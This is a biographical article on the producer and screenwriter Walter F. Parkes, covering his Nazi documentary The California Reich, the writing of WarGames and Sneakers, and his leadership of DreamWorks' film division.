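# Walter F. Parkes: documentary filmmaker, co-writer of WarGames and head of DreamWorks' film division

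## Yale, Stanford and The California Reich

Walter F. Parkes, born in Bakersfield, California, in 1951, is an American film producer and screenwriter. With Lawrence Lasker he wrote *WarGames* (1983), about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and *Sneakers* (1992), about a team paid to break into its clients' buildings. With his wife, Laurie MacDonald, he ran the film division of DreamWorks, the studio that Steven Spielberg co-founded in 1994. In *Walter F. Parkes*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes him as a pioneer of the "tech-thriller". His career matters outside Hollywood mainly because of *WarGames*. President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his advisers whether such a thing could happen, and a directive on the security of government computers followed in 1984. Parkes came to that script from anthropology and documentary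 film, and his first film was unrelated to computers.

Parkes earned his bachelor's degree cum laude from Yale in 1973, according to the reference entry *Parkes, Walter F. 1951- (Walter Parkes)*. He majored in anthropology (Woodward, 2004, *MacDonald, Laurie, and Parkes, Walter*). His future writing partner, Lasker, the son of the actress Jane Greer and the producer Edward Lasker, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that the two roomed together at Yale. They began writing together only after Lasker had moved back to California and Parkes had received an Oscar nomination.

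Sources agree less about Parkes's studies at Stanford. The reference entry lists a master's degree in communications. Woodward mentions graduate courses in documentary film but no degree. LittleSis' *Walter Parkes*, an entry in an online database of influential people, describes him as a Yale graduate who "attended" Stanford's School of Communications. The two subjects were probably the same, since a communication professor, Henry Breitrose, founded the documentary program in 1965, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keep It Real* (2003). The account closest in time, Jewish Telegraphic Agency's news report *Documentary on American Nazis Raises Issues and Concerns* (October 1978), says Parkes studied filmmaking at Stanford's graduate school. He did study film there, but only the reference entry mentions a degree.

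At Stanford he met Keith F. Critchlow, who had majored in psychology at Yale, and the two decided to make a film.

### Making the film

They found their subject in a local newspaper story about a Nazi Party demonstration. They planned to film the home lives as well as the political activities of local members of the National Socialist White People's Party, formerly George Lincoln Rockwell's American Nazi Party. The party itself claimed fewer than 2,000 members nationwide in 1976. The members in the film came from three California communities and were mostly blue-collar workers.

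Clete Roberts, a Los Angeles newsman who introduced the film on television in 1978, told viewers that Parkes and Critchlow needed three months to get inside a Nazi household and another eight before anyone let them film. Their approach resembled an anthropologist's, and later Stanford film students worked in a similar way. Stanford Magazine describes two students in 2003 who spent most of a month with a group of teenage boys before bringing a camera to the boys' school.

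The two men did nearly everything themselves. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *The California Reich Poses Dilemma*, a review published just before the television broadcast, credits both with producing, directing and filming. TCM's *Walter F. Parkes* lists Parkes as director, producer, cinematographer and editor, while Film Fest Gent's *The California Reich* lists both men as editors and Craig Safan as composer. None of these credits includes a backer, and it is still unclear who paid for the film. It runs 55 minutes. The 1978 press reports give 58, probably because they count the spoken introduction and closing that Roberts recorded for television.

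The film has no plot, but Holter (2026), in *Hella Hitler*, a fiftieth-anniversary essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books, finds its structure in two visits by the party's Bay Area members to San Francisco State University, where a faculty member had invited them to address a class. As the Nazis prepare for a demonstration on the campus, a leader tells them not to start any trouble. He says they will not need to, because the swastika turns people into "mush" and makes them lose control. On the first visit the Nazis end up shut in a campus office, quiet and anxious, with a much larger crowd of protesters outside. They then run for their vans alongside the filmmakers, and protesters catch and beat some of the slower Nazis.

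Much of the rest takes place in people's homes. Allen Vincent, the Bay Area leader, lives alone in one room in San Francisco after about twenty years in California reform schools and prisons. He calls himself a victim of loneliness and says he would like to end all loneliness one day. The San Francisco State University library's *American Nazis UC Berkeley c1966* describes news footage from about 1966 in which he was already speaking for the American Nazi Party, to a large crowd at Berkeley, many of whom were laughing at him.

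Ken McAllister, who owns a large collection of guns, complains that white Americans know nothing about National Socialism except what Hollywood has taught them. Holter notes that Parkes, one of the two young men filming him, would later run Steven Spielberg's production company. McAllister's wife shows off a sheet cake made to look like a Nazi flag and explains that the swastika is melted licorice. A former Marine with a houseful of weapons, evidently McAllister again, says that his fellow workers all make racist remarks but refuse when he asks them to join.

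Fred Surber, a staff sergeant in the U.S. Army, has recently paid a $200 fine for soliciting money and members for the party on Army property. Every Saturday he takes his preteen son James to party meetings. James would rather be out on his bike. He tells the filmmakers that it would probably hurt his father's feelings if he did not become a Nazi too.

Both Holter and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reviewer single out a small boy's answers to his mother. In the reviewer's account, Nazi families are watching a football game when a woman asks her four-year-old whom people should hate and destroy, and the child names Jews and, with a slur, Black people. Holter describes a boy, apparently the same one, saying that he wants to be a policeman because he wants to kill Black people.

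### Interviews without a narrator

*The California Reich* has no narration. Holter places it in the tradition of cinéma vérité, in which the filmmaker observes without intervening, and adds that Parkes and Critchlow recorded the Nazis' ideas without directly challenging them. This is broadly right, but the interviewing was more probing than this suggests. Flickers in Time's *The California Reich (1975)* (2021), a blog post, transcribes an exchange in which Surber denies that the Nazis murdered six million Jews and says most of them went to concentration camps. The interviewer does not dispute the history but asks, "What if it were true?" Surber answers that he really wishes it were and would like to go to Auschwitz and roll in the dirt.

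The hypothetical question left Surber nothing to dispute, whereas presenting him with documents would have started an argument about the documents. After his answer, it is hard to take the denial as an honest mistake about the facts. The film depends on moments like this, in which someone asks a short question, the subject goes further than any critic would have dared, and the editors leave the answer alone.

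Parkes and Critchlow make one statement of their own by ending the film with a quotation from the New York Times of the 1930s, which recalls that people had thought Hitler and his followers comical when there were only about a thousand of them. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reviewer, who otherwise admired the film, disputed the parallel, arguing that the United States was not the Weimar Republic and that a tiny party would need the same political and economic collapse to repeat Hitler's rise.

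### The Oscar nomination and the fight over television

The film was nominated for Documentary (Feature) at the 48th Academy Awards, on March 29, 1976, with Parkes and Critchlow as the named producers. According to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 48th Academy Awards*, the award went to *The Man Who Skied Down Everest*. The other nominees were *Fighting for Our Lives*, *The Incredible Machine* and Shirley MacLaine's *The Other Half of the Sky: A China Memoir*. Holter reports that the actor Burt Lancaster apparently helped by speaking up for the film. Another Stanford-trained filmmaker, Kristine Samuelson, who had finished the documentary program in 1973, shared a nomination that night for the short *Arthur and Lillie*. Parkes and Critchlow's film also played at Cannes that year, in a section called "L'air du temps", according to the Cannes Film Festival's *The California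 Reich*.

Amos Vogel reviewed *The California Reich* for *Film Comment*. Vogel came from a Jewish family in Vienna and had left as a teenager, shortly before Germany annexed Austria. He found the film "curiously cold" but instructive, and accurate about its subjects' mixture of silliness and menace. He thought it was useful because it let Americans discover that a person doesn't have to be German to be a Nazi. Most newspaper reviewers in 1976 suggested that the film was basically not antisemitic. Jewish organizations took up that question again two years later.

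They did so because of television. CBS showed portions on *60 Minutes* in February 1978, and PBS then offered the whole film to its 270 stations for broadcast on October 22. William J. McCarter, president of the Chicago station WTTW, refused to show what he called "almost a recruitment film" and knew of 20 to 30 other stations that had refused. Another station manager thought it "certainly pro-Nazi", and a representative of the Anti-Defamation League called it "incredibly immoral". New York's main public station postponed it until November out of concern for Jewish viewers. The timing was bad because a Nazi group from Chicago had spent months fighting for permission to march in Skokie, a suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived, and had marched in Chicago that July.

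McCarter's phrase seems to reflect a worry that the film gave the party a free hour of national television, which a group of under 2,000 people could never have bought. Because nobody in the film contradicts the members, a viewer who already half agrees with them hears their case without a reply.

According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency review, Parkes and Critchlow believed that Nazis who speak and act for themselves make the point, and that editorializing adds nothing. The reviewer agreed, predicting that viewers would be shocked, occasionally bored, and left with a sense of how ridiculous the Nazis were. Public television was less confident that viewers would get the point unaided, so the broadcast began and ended with statements by Roberts, who warned that the Nazis on screen could live next door. Jewish community executives settled on a "low-key" response and suggested that stations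 follow the broadcast with a discussion.

There is little evidence on whether the film recruited anyone. The party claimed just under 2,000 members in 1976, while an Anti-Defamation League study of March 1978 put total American Nazi membership at no more than 1,200. The drop may not be real, since one number comes from the party and the other from its opponents. Both also predate the PBS broadcast. Still, they give no sign that two years of screenings and an Oscar nomination had increased membership. The former Marine's complaint also counts against McCarter. The Marine's co-workers had heard the ideas and, by his account, shared many of the prejudices, but they still would not join.

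Holter has a different criticism, and I think most readers will find it the harder one to answer.

Holter does not object to the film "humanizing" Nazis, since they are human, and even credits it with showing how close they stand to the Army, the police and the family, institutions that other Americans trust. But Holter faults the film for giving little screen time to the protesters who chased the Nazis off the campus, and suggests that Parkes and Critchlow could also have talked to Holocaust survivors living in California, or to Black radical thinkers such as Angela Davis, who were then writing about fascism in America. Holter also notes that the film never mentions the Vietnam War, which the historian Kathleen Belew has identified as the event that turned the white power movement toward paramilitary violence. Four years after the film, gunmen from a coalition of Klansmen and Nazis shot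 and killed five anti-fascist demonstrators in Greensboro, North Carolina. Some of the coalition's members had belonged to the party that Parkes and Critchlow filmed.

The criticism that the film leaves out the Nazis' opponents is stronger than McCarter's because the filmmakers could have addressed it without a narrator. Interviews with the protesters would have answered the Nazis using the film's own method. But they would also have taken time from a 55-minute film whose value lies in what people said in their own homes, where the filmmakers could start shooting only after eleven months of groundwork. Nick Broomfield and Louis Theroux later took a different approach in their films about white supremacists, appearing as characters and needling their subjects on camera.

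*The California Reich* is the only film that TCM lists with Parkes as director, but he kept a documentary maker's working habits. When he and Lasker started on the story that became *WarGames*, they spent months visiting research institutes and military sites before they settled the plot. In 2008 Parkes told MovieWeb that they had not guessed how current the film would remain, and that they had approached it "more as reporters" because of Lasker's background in journalism and his own in anthropology and documentaries.

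## Writing WarGames and Sneakers with Lawrence Lasker

*WarGames* started in 1979 as a script called *The Genius*. Lasker had seen a television special on several geniuses, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was gradually losing his speech to illness. He wondered what would happen if Hawking worked out a unified theory of physics but could not tell anyone. Hawking would need a successor, and Lasker imagined a juvenile delinquent whose real problem was that he was too clever for the people around him. Parkes had come across a book about a middle-class family, in Kansas as he remembers it, whose child turned out to be a super-genius. They combined the two ideas. Nuclear war and computers entered the story only through research, as they explained in StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*.

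The scientist in this first version was an astrophysicist. According to We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016), the writers wanted John Lennon to play him until a gunman killed Lennon in December 1980.

### What the informants changed

The week after he and Parkes got a deal, Lasker called the Stanford Research Institute, whose information officer arranged about five meetings for them. The last was with a group of futurists, including Peter Schwartz, who asked whether they knew what the video game company Atari was doing and said the military was trying to piggyback on it. Schwartz thought this connection would bring the story's boy and dying scientist together. According to Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, he also saw a similarity between bright kids playing computer games and the adults watching radar screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that monitors for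 air and missile attacks. The scientist eventually became Stephen Falken, a computer scientist who had designed war games.

Schwartz had given them a place for the two characters to meet but no way for a schoolboy to get there. Keith Critchlow, Parkes's partner on the Nazi documentary, told them that computers could connect over telephone lines. Lasker told MEL Magazine that they hadn't known this was possible and that it made the story work.

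David Scott Lewis, a college student and hacker, showed Lasker and Parkes what a boy with a modem would actually do. Lewis told Fisher in *Q&A* that a friend of his, a secretary at the William Morris talent agency, introduced them in 1978 or 1979, as he remembers it. Lewis took Lasker to a computer users' meeting in Santa Ana and gave Parkes a demonstration, probably the first real hacking either writer had seen. He did a lot of what people now call war dialing, having a computer call many phone numbers in turn to find the ones that another computer answers. Hackers called it "demon dialing" before the film. Lasker could also call Lewis while writing a scene. When he asked how to make a computer play against itself, Lewis told him to set the number of players to zero, and the film's climax depends on that answer.

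Lewis says the hero, David Lightman, was based on him more than on anyone else "by far". Parkes told MovieWeb that David combined several kids they had met. Lewis clearly supplied much of the technique, but David gets into a military computer by accident while looking for a game, whereas Lewis did at least some of his hacking on contract, for people who knew about it. Lewis also went to monthly meetings at Hughes Aircraft.

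Lewis also interested them in space lasers and particle beams. In one draft, an intelligent program called "Uncle Ollie", for Omnipresent Laser Interceptor, ran a defensive laser in orbit. The writers dropped the idea as too speculative. In March 1983, less than three months before the film opened, Reagan proposed a missile defense that newspapers soon called "Star Wars". Lewis told MEL Magazine that he met the writers around the time of Reagan's plan, but he must be mistaken, since they had finished the script by then.

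The plot needed a secret computer that could be reached by telephone. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the military, and in its library he got to know Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had designed some of NORAD's systems. Ware told Lasker that officials were talking nonsense when they said their computers had no contact with the outside world, because people who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in. Nobody demonstrated a break-in at NORAD, but Ware's expert judgment about how people behave was better founded than most thrillers require. The script also needed a back door, a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security, and Falken has written one into his program without telling anybody.

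The writers had already settled on their message, that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons, when they met General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD. Lasker recalls that Hartinger loved it. Duncan Wilmore, an Air Force information officer who later played a major in the film, had let them join a VIP tour, and at the end Hartinger put a hand on each man's shoulder and said he understood they were writing a movie about him. Over a drink, he told them that the Defense Department was always pressing him to speed things up by taking humans out of the loop. He said there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he was in charge. The film's General Beringer, who resists automation, is modeled on him.

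### The plot as an argument

WarGames opens with two Air Force officers in a missile silo who get an order to launch, not knowing that it is a drill. The senior man takes his hand off the key, and many other crews fail the same test. John McKittrick, a computer specialist at NORAD, proposes replacing them with the WOPR, a machine that fights World War III as a game over and over to find ways to improve its score. This is the wrong decision, but McKittrick has a good case for it, because a threat to retaliate won't deter an enemy who suspects that the crews will refuse to launch.

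Then David, war dialing in search of a games company, reaches the WOPR. He gets in by guessing the password, Joshua, the name of Falken's dead son. The characters come to call the program Joshua too. David picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list of games and plays the Soviet side, and NORAD's screens show incoming missiles. He hangs up, but the program keeps playing because it is built to win and cannot tell a simulated war from a real one. When he asks it whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?"

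The officer in the silo did not know whether the attack was real either. He hesitated because he knew what turning the key would do. McKittrick's reform removes that hesitation, which was the only safeguard that would have worked against an unforeseen false alarm.

In *Is this a game, or is it real?*, Mandel (2021) reads Joshua's question more sympathetically, as an anticipation of how later computer games would blur the line between screen and world. That fits the film's place in the history of games, but the plot depends on the two remaining distinct. Falken persuades Beringer that the missiles on the screen are not real, Beringer waits, and people at the air bases that should have been destroyed answer the phone.

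The WOPR then tries to launch the missiles on its own by searching for the codes. The silos no longer have crews who could refuse. David and Falken get it to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that nobody wins.

### From tic-tac-toe to nuclear war

Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw between players who make no mistakes. The second player, O, cannot have a method that always wins, because the first player, X, could use it too. X would mark any square, then follow the method as if O had moved first, marking another free square whenever the method called for one X already held. An extra mark never hurts, so X would also win every game, which is impossible because both players cannot win the same game.

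X cannot force a win if O plays correctly. O can block a single threat to complete a line, so X has to make two threats at once. O can always prevent that, starting with a corner if X opens in the center and with the center if X opens anywhere else. Suppose X takes a corner, O the center and X the opposite corner. If O takes a third corner, X takes the fourth and threatens two lines, but if O plays on a side, every later move is a forced block and the board fills up with no line complete. O can also prevent a win in the other cases, and a computer can check them all, since there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill nine squares.

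The WOPR next runs through its scenarios for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". The conclusion is sound for a deliberate first strike, but it does not follow from tic-tac-toe. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, perfect play is worth 0 to each side, the same as not playing, so neither side gains by refusing a game. A nuclear war with no winner leaves both sides far below 0, which makes staying out the better choice.

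The result also depends on what the WOPR counts as a win. One character complains that people in the war room believe in "acceptable losses", and Mandel connects this to PD-59, President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting. The directive aimed to stop an enemy from achieving its war aims and to make it lose more than it gained. If the WOPR had scored its games by that standard, it might have counted some as wins.

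The film also doesn't address the fact that one country cannot rule out nuclear war by itself. A country that depends on deterrence has to convince the other side that it would retaliate if attacked, which was McKittrick's worry in the first place. By the end he has been wrong about the machine, but nobody has said what to do about the missile crews. On StarTalk the writers conceded that the moral can seem simplistic, though they thought it had got through to people, particularly in government.

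### The false alarm of November 1979

Lasker says he and Parkes were working in his Santa Monica apartment, wondering whether anyone would believe the plot, when he turned on the *CBS Evening News*. Walter Cronkite was reporting that the United States had gone on full-scale nuclear alert for three minutes the day before because of a simulation tape left in a computer. The report convinced them that audiences would accept the plot, so they turned off the television and went back to the script.

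Something very like this happened on 9 November 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning screens at NORAD. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects the claim, also made in newspapers, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD was testing software on its computers, and the test data got into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. Hartinger (1980), the writers' own informant, signed the letter reporting the inquiry's results to the Air Force chief of staff. Four months of work had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

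"Full-scale nuclear alert" is an exaggeration. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. According to Brown, officers at other command posts noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while the radars that should have detected them showed none. The officers judged the attack spurious in under six minutes, and nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force. But ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but he admitted that launching those aircraft was part of what needed correcting.

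The "three minutes" could have come from the November 1979 alarm or from two later ones in June 1980. Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes. But a news report of June 1980, NZPA-Reuter's *Second false ‘alert’*, gives three minutes as the length of each June alarm and six for November's. A faulty chip caused the June alarms, so the simulation in Lasker's story has to be November's. His "yesterday" also fits, because officials disclosed that alarm the day after it happened, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). The disclosure came on a Saturday, however, and Cronkite normally anchored on weekdays. The core of Lasker's story holds up, but he has probably combined two or three broadcasts in his memory over forty years.

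The Air Force Historical Foundation also credits the incident with inspiring the film, which it misdates to 1980. According to Lasker, the writers already had their plot, and the news only persuaded them to keep going.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained to the Senate that the real warning system's satellites and one set of its radars sent data directly to four separate command posts as well as through NORAD's analysis. Officers could compare the two, which is how they caught the June errors. In the film, a single computer controls every screen, and a teenager and a recluse have to persuade the officers to doubt it. The senators also stressed that only trained people could order any response. The real alarm made the film's central mistake, a simulation appearing on a live screen, believable, but the safeguards that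 contained that alarm were the ones McKittrick wants to abolish.

### Production and reception

Martin Brest, the first director of WarGames, worked on it for a year and a half. He fell out with one of the producers over control of the film and lost the job three weeks into shooting. John Badham replaced him and kept some of his scenes. Badham thought Brest had made the story too dark, and he found Matthew Broderick and Ally Sheedy stiff because they worried they would lose their jobs next. He shot his first scene with them twelve to fourteen times, then raced them around the sound stage and lost, which meant he had to sing to the crew.

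The change of tone altered the hero. Parkes told MovieWeb that the David he and Lasker wrote was edgier and more alienated, and that Broderick turned him into a nice kid with an enthusiasm. Parkes thought this helped the film enormously and wondered whether he and Lasker had been writing toward a stereotype. Lewis told Fisher that David was darker in the screenplay, and that the hacking was more detailed until the director decided audiences would not follow it. Lewis thought hackers would prefer the screenplay, but he liked the David on the screen better.

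Parkes also learned on set how an argument differs from a scene. Dabney Coleman, who played McKittrick, did not understand what his character was doing when he urged Beringer to take people out of the loop. Parkes gave him a long analysis of generations and chains of command. Coleman asked whether McKittrick was in a hurry, and whether he perhaps had three minutes before people stopped listening and had to say something outrageous to get their attention. Parkes said in 2008 that he still came back to that lesson.

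Tom Mankiewicz wrote additional scenes during shooting, and Walon Green worked as a script doctor, both without credit. Barry Corbin, who played Beringer, improvised his best-known line, about a spark plug.

The film cost $12 million and opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. It grossed $79.6 million in the United States and Canada, the fifth-highest total of the year, and about $125 million worldwide. Lasker and Parkes were nominated for the Oscar for best original screenplay, one of the film's three nominations. Roger Ebert gave it four stars out of four. Robert Denerstein of the *Rocky Mountain News* liked it less on reflection, because the adults never seem to ask the obvious questions. His criticism is consistent with the record of November 1979, when the real officers began asking those questions within a minute.

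Robert Bloch, who wrote the novel *Psycho*, praised the film in *Starlog* magazine as an "entertaining fantasy" but could not accept David as a hero, because he lies and cheats as if life were a game. David does change his school grades, break into computers and trick a pay phone into giving him a free call. He is punished to some extent, since he nearly destroys the world and is terrified by it, but nobody holds the smaller offenses against him. Badham's lighter touch makes Bloch's complaint stronger, because Broderick's charm makes acts seem playful that viewers might have judged in an alienated David.

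### Sneakers

Lasker and Parkes got the idea for *Sneakers* from tiger teams in 1981, while they were still researching *WarGames*. Tiger teams are specialists hired to break into a client's buildings or computers to find the weak points. The film reached theaters in September 1992. Lewis, who did not work on *Sneakers*, told Fisher that *WarGames* was supposed to cover computer security and *Sneakers* physical security, and that people exaggerate the connection between the two films.

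Robert Redford joined first, and the chance to work with him drew in Phil Alden Robinson, who had shown little interest until then. Robinson directed Sneakers and shared the writing credit with Lasker and Parkes. Redford plays Martin Bishop, a fugitive former hacker whose team steals a mathematician's black box, which can break any code protecting American computer systems. The men who hired Bishop turn out to work for Cosmo, his old hacking partner, who wants to erase financial records and make rich and poor equal. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes communications, paid for the box and wants it back.

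Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method, advised on the mathematics. Anyone who found a fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers could read whatever RSA protected, so the box exaggerates a real possibility. During production, men claiming to be from naval intelligence told Robinson that he could not show a hand-held decoding device. Alarmed, he consulted a studio lawyer before he realized that someone in the cast had set up a prank.

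The film cost $23 million and grossed $105.2 million. Kenneth Turan of the *Los Angeles Times* enjoyed its humor and twists. Ebert found it entertaining in places but thin, and Vincent Canby wrote in the *New York Times* that it seemed to have been buried alive for twenty years.

Nobody in *WarGames* wants a war, and the danger comes from a machine that misunderstands what it is doing, a flaw that better engineering might have fixed. The box in *Sneakers* works perfectly and is dangerous because of whoever has it, so better engineering would only make it worse. Bishop trusts neither Cosmo nor the NSA with the box and removes its core component before handing it over. A news report then announces that the Republican National Committee has gone bankrupt, while Amnesty International, Greenpeace and the United Negro College Fund have received large anonymous donations. The audience is meant to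 cheer, although Bishop has apparently done, on a smaller scale, what he stopped Cosmo from doing.

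## Producing films and running DreamWorks' film division

Parkes started producing Hollywood films while he and Lasker were still writing together, and producing soon became his main work. His first fiction feature as a producer was the comedy *Volunteers* (1985), made with Richard Shepherd. He and Lasker then produced three films before *Sneakers*. In *Project X* (1987), Matthew Broderick plays an airman who trains chimpanzees on a flight simulator, then learns that the Air Force plans to give them fatal doses of radiation to find out how long a pilot could keep flying in a nuclear war. In *True Believer* (1989), a burned-out radical lawyer takes the case of a man imprisoned for murder. Parkes turned it into a short-lived ABC series, *Eddie Dodd*, in 1991.

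Parkes and Lasker produced *Awakenings* (1990), based on Oliver Sacks's book about patients who had been almost motionless for decades and revived when a doctor gave them a new drug. As its producers, they were nominated for the Academy Award for Best Picture. It was Parkes's third nomination, after one for a documentary and one for a screenplay.

Parkes told MovieWeb in 2008 that about 80 percent of his work as a producer was development, the stage in which an idea becomes a script that a studio will pay to make. Once people wanted to make the script, he said, the job was easy. He missed the high of having written something people liked, but not facing a blank screen.

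His other partner was Laurie MacDonald, whom he met in 1982 and married the next year. She had produced news and documentaries at the San Francisco station KRON before joining Columbia Pictures, where she became a vice president of production. In *MacDonald, Laurie, and Parkes, Walter*, Woodward counts *True Believer* as the couple's first production together, but *Parkes, Walter F. 1951- (Walter Parkes)* names only Lasker as Parkes's co-producer. Columbia released the film, so MacDonald may have worked on it for the studio.

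The couple's company, Aerial Pictures, is usually dated to 1991. But *MacDonald, Laurie 1954(?)-* dates her work there from 1988, when she left Columbia, and they may have been in business for some time before the company had a studio deal. Aerial moved from Columbia to Fox in 1993. Late that year Spielberg, a friend since the two couples had watched an old movie together, hired them to run his company, Amblin Entertainment. Its longtime producer, Kathleen Kennedy, had left. They took over in early 1994, and within months Spielberg asked them to help build a studio.

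### Who approved the films

Spielberg, the former Disney executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and the record mogul David Geffen announced DreamWorks in October 1994. Each agreed to put up $33 million, according to The New Republic's *Three On A Match*. Investors supplied $2.7 billion in all, according to PopMatters' *‘The Men Who Would Be King’ Reveals the Stuff That DreamWorks Was Undone By*. Parkes and MacDonald, who had never run a studio, became co-heads of the film division.

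Parkes and MacDonald looked for material, hired writers and worked through drafts with them. They shared with Spielberg the power to approve, or greenlight, live-action films, according to a May 2000 company announcement carried by Digital Journal. The couple also developed the films that Spielberg might direct himself. Woodward describes MacDonald as more business-minded and Parkes as the one with a writer's skills, and they claimed to agree about most things.

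Katzenberg controlled animation. Geffen told the Los Angeles Times in April 1999 (*Changes Afoot at DreamWorks*) that Katzenberg also attended every live-action development meeting but would not get more involved than that. Katzenberg had years of experience running a studio and thought himself better qualified than Parkes, according to Nicole LaPorte's history of the company, *The Men Who Would Be King* (2010). LaPorte told the Los Angeles Times (*New DreamWorks book on what went wrong*, 2010) that Katzenberg and Geffen always deferred to Spielberg. Spielberg therefore had the final say on live action, and Parkes's authority depended on Spielberg's trust in him. One of LaPorte's sources thought that someone who knew nothing about the company would have taken Parkes for the boss.

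The division's reporting lines sometimes overlapped. When Bob Cooper, the head of production under Parkes and MacDonald, left in 1999, Katzenberg temporarily took the job, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. In the May 2000 announcement, Katzenberg joked that the couple were his bosses. A year later DreamWorks hired Michael De Luca from New Line Cinema for Cooper's old post, and De Luca reported to both Parkes and Katzenberg, according to Screen Daily's *De Luca named production chief at DreamWorks*.

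Katzenberg and Parkes also wanted different films. In the late 1990s Katzenberg complained that the schedule had no big action picture. Parkes replied that if DreamWorks needed a big summer movie, he might not be the right person for the job. The reply was surprising because Parkes had already worked on two summer hits for other studios. He had been an executive producer of *Twister* (1996) and a producer of *Men in Black* (1997), which became the highest-grossing film in Columbia's history.

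### Gladiator and Minority Report

*Gladiator* (2000), which DreamWorks made with Universal, is a good example of how Parkes did the job. During the shoot in Malta, he spent two weeks on the set working on the script and dealing with production problems. His executive producer credit understates this work, since the title usually means a more distant role, such as financing or supervision.

The film earned more than $100 million in the United States in 17 days and won Best Picture. LittleSis' *Laurie MacDonald* wrongly describes MacDonald as the Oscar-winning producer of *Gladiator*, *American Beauty* and *A Beautiful Mind*. The Oscars went to those films' credited producers, who included neither her nor Parkes.

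He had worked the same way on the studio's first release, *The Peacemaker* (1997). George Clooney, shooting in Slovakia, was furious at having to learn new lines that Parkes kept faxing from Los Angeles. Parkes was head of the studio and a producer of the film as well as the person rewriting it, so Clooney could not easily complain to anyone above him. LaPorte writes that Parkes's "incessant intrusions" made filmmakers doubt that DreamWorks was as friendly to artists as it claimed.

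Some writers anonymously told *MovieMaker* that working under Parkes was a nightmare, but Bob Gordon, who wrote *Galaxy Quest* and *Men in Black II*, compared it to having a fellow surgeon in the operating room. Parkes could hire Gordon again, which gave Gordon a reason to speak well of him, and the critics probably stayed anonymous for the same reason. The producer Gale Anne Hurd thought studios run by writers made more literate scripts, and cited the Oscar nominations for *Road to Perdition* and *Catch Me If You Can*, though neither film was nominated for its script.

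*Minority Report* (2002), which Spielberg directed, was closer to Parkes's older interests. It is set in Washington in 2054, where police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Peter Schwartz, the futurist who had pointed Parkes and Lasker toward computer games when they were writing *WarGames*, reportedly helped gather experts for Spielberg in 1999 to work out what daily life would look like in 2054. Parkes belonged to the Global Business Network, a forecasting firm that Schwartz had co-founded. He may well have connected Schwartz with Spielberg, although his membership doesn't prove it.

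The reference entry lists Parkes as both "producer" and "studio executive" on *Minority Report*, so he was supervising his own production. The film did well, but DreamWorks did not get much of the money. Taylor (2020), in *The King's Deathbed*, an essay on the film site The Solute, explains that on Spielberg's two films with Tom Cruise, the co-financing studios took a share of the profits, and Spielberg and Cruise took large percentages of the box office.

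### What he produced and what he oversaw

Lists of Parkes's films often mix three kinds of work. He was a producer of *The Peacemaker*, *Minority Report*, *The Ring*, *Catch Me If You Can* and *The Terminal*. He was an executive producer of *Amistad*, *Deep Impact*, *Gladiator*, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and *Road to Perdition*. As head of the division, he oversaw *Saving Private Ryan*, *American Beauty*, *A Beautiful Mind*, *Almost Famous* and *Collateral*, which other people produced. Woodward states that the couple produced seven films in 2002, but Parkes was only an executive producer on two of them.

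Parkes oversaw most of DreamWorks' best-known successes. *Saving Private Ryan*, a co-production with Paramount, was the top-grossing film of 1998 in the United States and took more than £290 million worldwide, according to The Independent. DreamWorks then won three consecutive Best Picture awards, for *American Beauty*, *Gladiator* and *A Beautiful Mind*, the last two shared with Universal. Cooper had been the executive in charge of *American Beauty*. David Thomson, who reviewed LaPorte's book for The New Republic, thought it was the one live-action film that only DreamWorks could have made.

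Taylor gives budgets and box-office totals for many of the studio's films, including these:

| Film | Parkes's role | Budget | Box office |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amistad* (1997) | Executive producer | $36 million | $44.2 million |
| *Road Trip* (2000) | Studio head only | $16 million | $119.8 million |
| *Old School* (2003) | Studio head only | $24 million | $87 million |
| *House of Sand and Fog* (2003) | Studio head only | $16.5 million | $16.9 million |
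| *The Terminal* (2004) | Producer | $60 million | $219.4 million |
| *Lemony Snicket's A Series of Unfortunate Events* (2004) | Producer | about $140 million | $211.5 million |
| *Collateral* (2004) | Studio head only | $65 million | $221 million |
| *Anchorman* (2004) | Studio head only | $26 million | $90.6 million |
| *EuroTrip* (2004) | Studio head only | $25 million | $20.8 million |

Cinemas keep roughly half of what audiences pay, and these budgets leave out advertising, so a film that grosses less than twice its budget has probably lost money in theaters. *Lemony Snicket* fell short of that threshold, and the studio never got the franchise it wanted. Other expensive disappointments included *The Legend of Bagger Vance*, which cost $80 million, and *The Last Castle*, a prison thriller with Robert Redford that cost $72 million.

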